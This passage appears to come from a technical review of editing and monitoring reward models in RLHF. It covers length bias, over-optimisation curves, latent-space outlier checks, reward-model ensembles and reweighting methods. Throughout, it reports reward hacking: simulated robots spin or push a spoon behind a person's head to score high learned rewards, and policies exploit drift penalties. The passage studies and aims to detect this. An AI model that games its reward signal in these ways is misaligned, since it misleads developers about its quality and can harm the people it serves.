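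Most of DIR's gain over "Base" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. Without TriviaQA, the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 0.9. The policy probably learned to state its answers in a form that the test accepts, since training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught it so many facts. A policy that Li and colleagues trained with ordinary direct preference optimization, without length correction, scored 55.1 on the same test. The gains for the other policy are more convincing because eight of the nine scores rose and no single benchmark accounts for most of the improvement.

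The length penalty is the closest of these to a correction applied after the reward model is trained, because it subtracts 0.001 times the length from each reward during PPO. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores relative to "Base" by eight points on GSM8K, seven on MMLU (general knowledge) and ten on coding. The policy may have stopped writing out steps that it needed, though Li and colleagues don't investigate this. The same penalty slightly raised the other policy's average score, so a fixed penalty can be too strong for one policy and harmless for another.

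DIR also produced shorter answers. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the baseline. An AI judge preferred its answers in 54.3% of comparisons, which is just under two standard errors above 50% (with 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points).

It is less clear that removing a length bias caused these improvements. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues found a correlation between reward and length of 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 with DIR. This is a small change, and the correlation is pooled over many prompts. In their training data, the preferred responses were on average shorter than the rejected ones, so an ordinary reward model might have learned to favour shorter answers to a given prompt. If it did, removing the influence of length should have made the policy's answers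 longer. Measuring the correlation within prompts, on the policy's own responses, would help settle this.

Li and colleagues also added the debiasing term to direct preference optimization. The win rate against the base model rose from 44.1% to 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 45.3% for the other policy. All four figures are below 50%, so the debiasing term reduced the harm from this training but didn't produce a policy that the judge preferred to the base model. Li and colleagues report that the term raised the other policy's benchmark average by 6.84 points, to 60.12, but the nine scores in their table average 56.34, which makes the gain 3.06.

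Li and colleagues recorded reward and KL divergence during PPO, and say that training with DIR was more stable and produced higher rewards. But each reward model scores on its own scale, so a higher reward from one model than from another doesn't mean the policy is better. The benchmark table doesn't report variation between repeated runs.

### Gold reward against KL divergence

Neither Fein and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a curve of gold reward against KL divergence for an edited reward model. Such a curve would show whether an edit delays over-optimisation or only improves the early results. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. Correcting a bias that affects ordinary responses should raise α, but it won't necessarily lower β. The correction could raise β if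 stronger selection favours flaws that the edit left in place or made worse.

Suppose the original reward has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and an edit changes these to 1.2 and 0.3. The gold rewards would then be:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

A developer who tested only n = 16 would conclude that the edit had worked, but testing only n = 1,024 would suggest that it had done harm. The edited reward also peaks earlier, at a KL divergence of 4 nats instead of 6.25. In the results of Liu and colleagues, the edit's advantage in quality shrank between n = 16 and n = 256, from 0.13 to 0.01 for one policy and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the other. This could reflect the start of a crossover or random variation in the scores.

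With best-of-n, a developer can draw the whole curve from one large set of responses. If m responses to a prompt are sorted from lowest to highest reward, the chance that the i-th is the best of n chosen at random is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's gold reward by this chance and adding up the results gives the expected gold reward for any n up to m. A set of 256 responses to each of 100 prompts would need 25,600 gold scores. The same scores would serve for both the original and the edited reward, because an edit changes the order of the responses but not the responses themselves.

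Policy training needs a separate curve, because a trained policy can learn to write responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. A developer would have to save the policy at intervals during training, use samples from each saved policy to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy, and repeat the runs with several seeds. If the curve for the edited reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence, the developer could train for longer and get a better policy. If the curve was higher only at the start, the developer would need to stop earlier than with the original reward.

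## Checking for distribution shift during training and responding to it

Training a policy against an edited reward model changes both the scoring rule and the responses. Either can change the mean reward, so it helps to separate their effects before looking for distribution shift.

### Separating the edit from the policy

Let r be the original reward, r′ the edited reward, π₀ the reference policy and π₁ the policy after some training. Adding and subtracting the reference policy's mean edited reward gives

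E_π₁[r′] − E_π₀[r] = (E_π₀[r′] − E_π₀[r]) + (E_π₁[r′] − E_π₀[r′]).

The first bracket is the effect of the edit on the reward for a fixed set of responses, and the second is the effect of the new policy under the edited reward. To calculate both, a developer keeps a sample of the reference policy's responses and scores it with the original and edited reward models.

In this invented example, the edit removes the reward for repetition but leaves part of the reward for lists:

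| Response | Original reward | Edited reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Long, repetitive | 3 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Long, with lists | 3 | 2 | 10% | 60% |

The mean reward falls from 2.0 to 1.6 because the edit to the reward model lowered the mean on the old responses by 0.9, and training then raised the mean edited reward by 0.5. Without this breakdown, the fall could be misread as training having made the policy worse at earning reward.

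The split depends on the order of the two steps. Under the original reward, the policy's change adds 0.6, and the edit then subtracts 1.0 from the mean of the new responses. The edit costs more on the new responses because more of them are long. For a projection, r′ − r equals −α(w·p)(p·h), so the edit's effect on the new responses minus its effect on the old ones is

−α(w·p)·(average p·h under π₁ − average p·h under π₀).

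This difference shows how far the policy has moved along the direction that the edit removed. If the original head rewarded that direction and the difference grows more negative, the policy is producing more of the attribute even though the edited head no longer rewards it directly.

The first bracket alone says little about training, since much of it may be a constant that the optimiser ignores.

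### High scores for bad behaviour

The policy's gain of 0.5 in the example could be an improvement or an exploit. If the true quality of each response equals its edited reward, average quality rises from 1.1 to 1.6. If the lists instead make answers so hard to read that their quality is 0, average quality falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Every response has the same edited reward in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart using the mean reward or even the full distribution of rewards, and needs other information about the responses.

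Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced clear cases of this in simulated robots. They trained small reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements, with the task's true reward supplying the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
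|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. States with high reward in the training data had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. Spinning took the speed far beyond anything in the data. In the feeding task, nearly every training movement approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

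The learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks, which rules out poor optimisation as the cause. Language model developers don't have a policy trained on the true reward, but they can use the reward model to score answers that experts trust. If the policy scores far higher, either it has surpassed the experts or the reward model is wrong, so it is worth having someone read the policy's answers.

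### Measuring the attribute again

The most direct check on an edit is to recompute the within-prompt correlation between the attribute and the edited reward on the current policy's responses. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, so checking length takes almost no extra work, although checking flattery would require a detector. With 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.013, so a rise to 0.05 would be easy to see. Luo and colleagues' covariance check for robots is similar but uses the policy before training.

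A low correlation between reward and an attribute such as length can be misleading late in training. Once nearly every response is long, length can't explain much of the remaining difference in reward, as happened at high optimisation pressure in the earlier example with four responses. A developer should therefore track the average amount of the attribute as well as its correlation with reward.

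Plotting the average reward for several ranges of length would reveal curved relationships between length and reward, which the correlation misses. A more serious limitation is that the check covers only attributes someone has thought to measure, and the policy may have started exploiting a different one.

### Outliers in the reward model's latent space

Outlier detection looks for responses that the reward model represents very differently from those of the reference policy, and it requires no list of attributes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model built for this purpose. It compresses each response into a short list of numbers, the latent representation s, and computes the reward from s. Training combines the usual preference loss with a penalty on the KL divergence between the distribution of s for each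 response and a standard normal distribution. The penalty discourages the network from keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences.

The reference policy's responses give s an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response from them is

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

The Mahalanobis distance D measures deviations relative to normal variation. If one latent number usually varies by 0.1 and another by 2, a change of 1 counts as 10 units in the first and 0.5 in the second. If the latent vector s follows a normal distribution with K dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which gives each response a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag responses with p-values below a threshold such as 0.01, and call the flagged share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. That threshold would flag about 1% of the reference policy's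 responses, so a rise well above 1% is the warning sign.

Miao and colleagues studied four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters across 15 datasets. They found that reward-hacked responses lay far from the reference policy's responses, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by checking for common patterns of reward hacking. The results therefore show that the distance picks out faults GPT-4 can recognise, but not how well the distance detects unfamiliar ones.

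Miao and colleagues note in a footnote that they observed these outliers only in InfoRM's compact latent space, not in standard reward models. The reward models edited by Fein and colleagues and by BiasReducer are standard ones, so a developer editing such a model would first have to test whether the method works on it.

Editing only the reward head leaves the hidden state unchanged, so every response has the same distance before and after the edit. Developers therefore don't have to refit μ and Σ, but the distance doesn't show whether the edited head rewards the outliers. A developer could check this by comparing the edited head's rewards for flagged and unflagged responses to the same prompt.

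Testing responses one at a time also misses a small shift in all of them. If every response moves by half a standard deviation along one latent dimension, a test on that dimension alone flags about 2% of them instead of 1%, and a test over many dimensions flags even fewer. Comparing averages is much more sensitive, because with 1,000 responses the same shift is about 16 standard errors of the mean.

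### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several reward models trained on the same task should agree on familiar responses and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this idea to make the reward more cautious. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the initial reward head and the order of the examples. They then optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the mean score minus λ times the variance. With λ = 0.5, two invented cases look like this:

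| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the first case, one model is probably wrong, and both cautious scores cancel the effect of its error. In the second, all five models may share the same error, and neither score reduces its effect.

Coste and colleagues judged the results with a larger gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no over-optimisation with either cautious score, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Optimising the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation with those wrong labels. In PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably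 lowered the final gold reward.

The main objection to ensembles is that their members' errors may not be independent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) for the finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, since all the members can overestimate the same unfamiliar responses. Shared errors are likely for a fault such as length bias, because five models trained on the same preference pairs will all learn that longer answers tended to win, even if their seeds differ.

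A developer who uses disagreement to monitor training should first subtract each model's average reward for the prompt, which preference training leaves arbitrary.

Disagreement between reward heads can also reveal an unreliable edit. A developer could fit the edit several times on random subsets of the data and compare the resulting heads, which takes little compute because they share one network. This would be useful for a method like HARVE, which may estimate a direction from only about ten pairs. If the heads increasingly disagreed about the policy's new responses, the policy would be moving into a region where the edit depends on which examples were used to fit it. The comparison would not catch errors in the shared hidden state.

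### Agreement with independent scores

The checks above use only the reward model or measured attributes. On some tasks, a developer can also use a program to check whether a response is good, by running code against test cases or comparing maths answers with known solutions.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, measured how well rewards predict such scores. They grouped responses with similar rewards, calculated the average reward and average actual score of each group, and fitted a straight line through the groups. R² is the share of the variation in actual scores that the line explains. They did this for policies from the start, middle and end of training, and for subsets of each policy's responses:

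| Policy | All responses | Highest-scoring response only | Highest- and lowest-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.952 |
| Middle | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.956 |
| End | 0.876 | 0.431 | 0.946 |

For all responses, R² hardly changed during training, so this check found little sign of distribution shift. The reward model had not been edited.

These figures probably overstate the reward model's accuracy on individual responses, because averaging within groups removes most of the noise. Suppose the chance of a correct response rises evenly from 20% to 80% over the range of rewards. The group averages then lie close to a straight line, and R² is near 1. For individual responses, which are either right or wrong, R² is only 0.12.

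R² also depends on the spread of the rewards. If R² starts at 0.90 and the spread halves, R² falls to 0.69 even if the line and the scatter around it stay the same. This may explain much of the low R² for the highest-scoring responses, whose rewards vary less, and the high R² for the mixture of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Zhang and colleagues used R² to choose which responses to train on, and a wide spread may be useful for that. But when R² is used to check for shift, a fall could simply mean that the policy's responses have become more alike.

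Fitting a new line for each policy can hide another problem, because R² stays the same if the reward model overrates every response from the new policy by the same amount. The policy may have gained this extra reward by moving to a style the reward model overrates. A developer can detect this by comparing new responses with old ones.

Dai and colleagues paired responses generated during training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that was impossible at that point according to a model of the reward training data. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. With 100 pairs of each kind, this difference would be about 2.7 standard errors. Unsupported responses became more common as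 training went on, so part of the difference could come from the stage of training rather than the unsupported tokens.

An accuracy check on an edited reward should include two kinds of response pair. Comparisons between two responses from the current policy show whether the next update is likely to help. Comparisons between the current policy's responses and the reference policy's show whether the changes so far have been improvements.

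### Whose responses the check uses

A check can give the opposite verdict on different responses. Tien and colleagues show this with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores certain differences with no effect on the best policy, such as a change of scale. EPIC needs a set of states and actions over which to compare the rewards. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between several learned rewards and the true reward, first on states from the preference data and then on states that policies reached during reinforcement learning:

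| Learned reward | Distance on preference data | Distance on states from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Trained with correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |

On the preference data, the reward trained with wrong labels seemed closer to the true reward than the one trained with correct labels, but on states from reinforcement learning it seemed further away. The larger network also looked better than the smaller one on the preference data and worse on the states from reinforcement learning.

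An EPIC distance D corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 1 − 2D². In terms of correlation, the first reversal is small, from 0.963 against 0.946 to 0.946 against 0.966, and the table gives averages over three seeds without their spread. The change is much greater in the second comparison, where the larger network's correlation with the true reward was 0.91 on the preference data and almost exactly zero on the states from reinforcement learning.

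The result doesn't always reverse. When Tien and colleagues hid some of the relevant information from the reward network, its distance from the true reward was greater on both sets of states. These findings come from small networks and simulated robots, but an edited reward model may likewise do better than the original on a benchmark and worse on the responses of a policy trained against it.

It would also be unfair to compare an original and an edited reward on the responses of only one trained policy. Training selects responses that the reward in use overrates, so each reward will tend to look worst on responses from the policy trained on it. If a developer tests both rewards only on responses from the policy trained on the edited reward, the original reward has an advantage, because training did not select those responses for the original reward's errors. Testing both rewards on responses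 from both policies would show how much of the difference comes from this selection.

### Reweighting the preference data

When a check detects harmful shift, the simplest response is to stop and go back to an earlier version of the policy. Collecting new human preferences on the current policy's responses would allow training to continue, but it is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead retrain the reward model on its old preference pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. Their method is called OCRM. In principle, the weight for a pair is

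π(y_w|x)·π(y_l|x) / [π_ref(y_w|x)·π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and π is the current policy. People's preferences between two given responses don't depend on which policy wrote them, so the preference probabilities cancel.

Reweighting matters because a reward model may be too simple to fit human preferences everywhere. Even with unlimited data from the reference policy, it would learn the best approximation for that policy's responses, which may be a poor one for the current policy's. Reweighting moves the best fit towards the current policy's responses, but it can't add information about kinds of response that are missing from the data.

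Exact weights would be very uneven, since the probability of a long text can change by many orders of magnitude. If one pair in 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the data are worth only about four equally weighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues therefore divide the new probability by a mixture of 90% of the old probability and 10% of the new one, instead of by the old probability alone, and raise the ratio to the power 0.001. The mixture caps the ratio at 10, so no weight can exceed about 1.002. A pair that has become e^50 times less likely still has a weight of about 0.95.

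They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and to answer general requests. A gold reward model compared the results with reference answers, giving these win rates in per cent:

| Policy and task | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | OCRM with three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
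| Pythia 1B, general requests | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general requests | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains on summaries are large, but the gains on general requests are only about three points. The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations below three points, and the other rows each come from one seed.

The gain is surprisingly large for weights that are so nearly equal. OCRM also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty at every stage, which lets the policy move further from where it began, and it restarts the optimiser and value model. These changes could account for some of the gain, and we can't separate their effect from that of reweighting using the win rates above.

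Retraining changes the hidden states, so a developer who uses OCRM with an edited reward model would have to refit the edit. Refitting the edit is easier than updating the preferences because measuring an attribute such as length doesn't require human labels. The developer can therefore use fresh responses from the current policy instead of reweighting old ones.

### Keeping the policy on familiar responses

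Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and discourage responses that it can't score accurately. An ordinary KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including moves towards responses that the reward model scores accurately. Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO (Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization), penalises only tokens outside the reward model's training data.

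To identify those tokens, they keep the reward model's original language-model head and train it to predict the next token in the preference data. During policy training, BSPO sets the estimated value of any unsupported token to the lowest possible value. Once the policy stops using these tokens, the remaining tokens have the same values as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues prove that the ideal version of the method improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. In practice, a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the result depends on a probability cut-off.

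BSPO would not stop a policy from exploiting a fault that the reward model learned from its training data, since long answers full of familiar phrases are well supported by that data. A response can also be unusual as a whole even when each token is a likely continuation of the ones before it, as in a list that never ends. If the reward model has been edited, the examples used to fit the edit may also cover a much narrower range than the preference data. A probe fitted on rewritten maths solutions may be unreliable on a poem, even if the original reward model was trained on thousands of poems.

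Miao and colleagues use the distance D from their outlier test as a penalty, subtracting γD from the reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 compared a policy trained with this penalty to one trained on InfoRM alone. On harmlessness prompts, it preferred the policy trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the InfoRM-only policy in 16%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28% and 24%.

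A penalty for drifting from the preference data can become another target for exploitation. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish states in the preference data from those the policy reached, and used it to penalise drift. Performance got worse because the policy exploited the classifier as well. A developer who adds a measure of drift to the reward should therefore monitor the result with a different measure.

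### Updating the reward from the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's own hidden states into the reward model through an added attention layer and combines the result with the reward model's usual hidden state. The policy's share of this combination starts at zero and grows during training. After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention layer and the reward head of the reward model.

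R2M raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2–8.0% and length-controlled win rates by 2.9–6.1% when used with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. R2M also raised the win rate on summaries by 6.3%.

R2M updates the reward model using that model's own rankings, without new judgements of quality. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. If the highest-scoring response is padded, the update strengthens the preference for it. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between rewards within a group. The policy's hidden states may help the reward model distinguish responses that it previously confused, but the training labels can't correct a ranking that is already wrong.

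These updates could also undo an edit. For a linear head w with h_top and h_bottom as the hidden states of the two responses, a step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes w by a positive multiple of h_top − h_bottom. The head's weight on a removed direction p therefore changes in proportion to

p·(h_top − h_bottom).

If the highest-scoring responses tend to be longer, the head starts to reward length again, even if the edit had set the weight on length to zero. A developer could repeat the projection after every update. With R2M, they would also need to re-estimate p periodically, because the head's input vector includes hidden states from the policy, which keeps changing.

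### Choosing the edit again

BiasReducer needs no preference labels to choose among its prepared edits, so a developer could repeat the selection during training. Each selection could use a fairly small sample, since Liu and colleagues found that 100 examples led to the same choice as the full set in 89% of trials.

Agreement with the full-data choice shows that the selection is stable on small samples from a fixed benchmark, but not that the choice was the best one. If a developer repeated the selection 20 times during training with 100 examples each time, about two of the choices would differ from the full-data choice through sampling alone. Switching only when two successive samples agree would avoid most of the switches caused by sampling.

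There is some evidence that the best edit depends on the responses. Liu and colleagues compared choosing an edit separately for each benchmark with using the single edit that had performed best on ordinary preference pairs. The separately chosen edits gained more on Arena-StyleConflict (15.7 points against 10.1) and JudgeBiasBench (6.0 against 1.0), but slightly less on RM-Bench-Hard (6.2 against 6.6). The differences between these benchmarks may be larger or smaller than the changes in a policy's responses during training.

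Liu and colleagues did not test reselection as a repair during training, where replacing one edit with another could cause the policy to alternate between faults. Suppose a length edit leads the policy to flatter users more, and the next selection replaces it with an edit for sycophancy. This restores the reward for length, so training again pushes the policy towards longer answers. Keeping the old edit and adding the new one avoids this, but each additional edit lowers accuracy, and the total loss is limited to two points.

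Reselection also reuses directions and strengths that BiasReducer estimated from ordinary preference pairs, and these may no longer suit the policy's responses. A developer can estimate a new direction from fresh responses without preference labels, but setting its strength is harder because the accuracy budget depends on labelled pairs that predate those responses.
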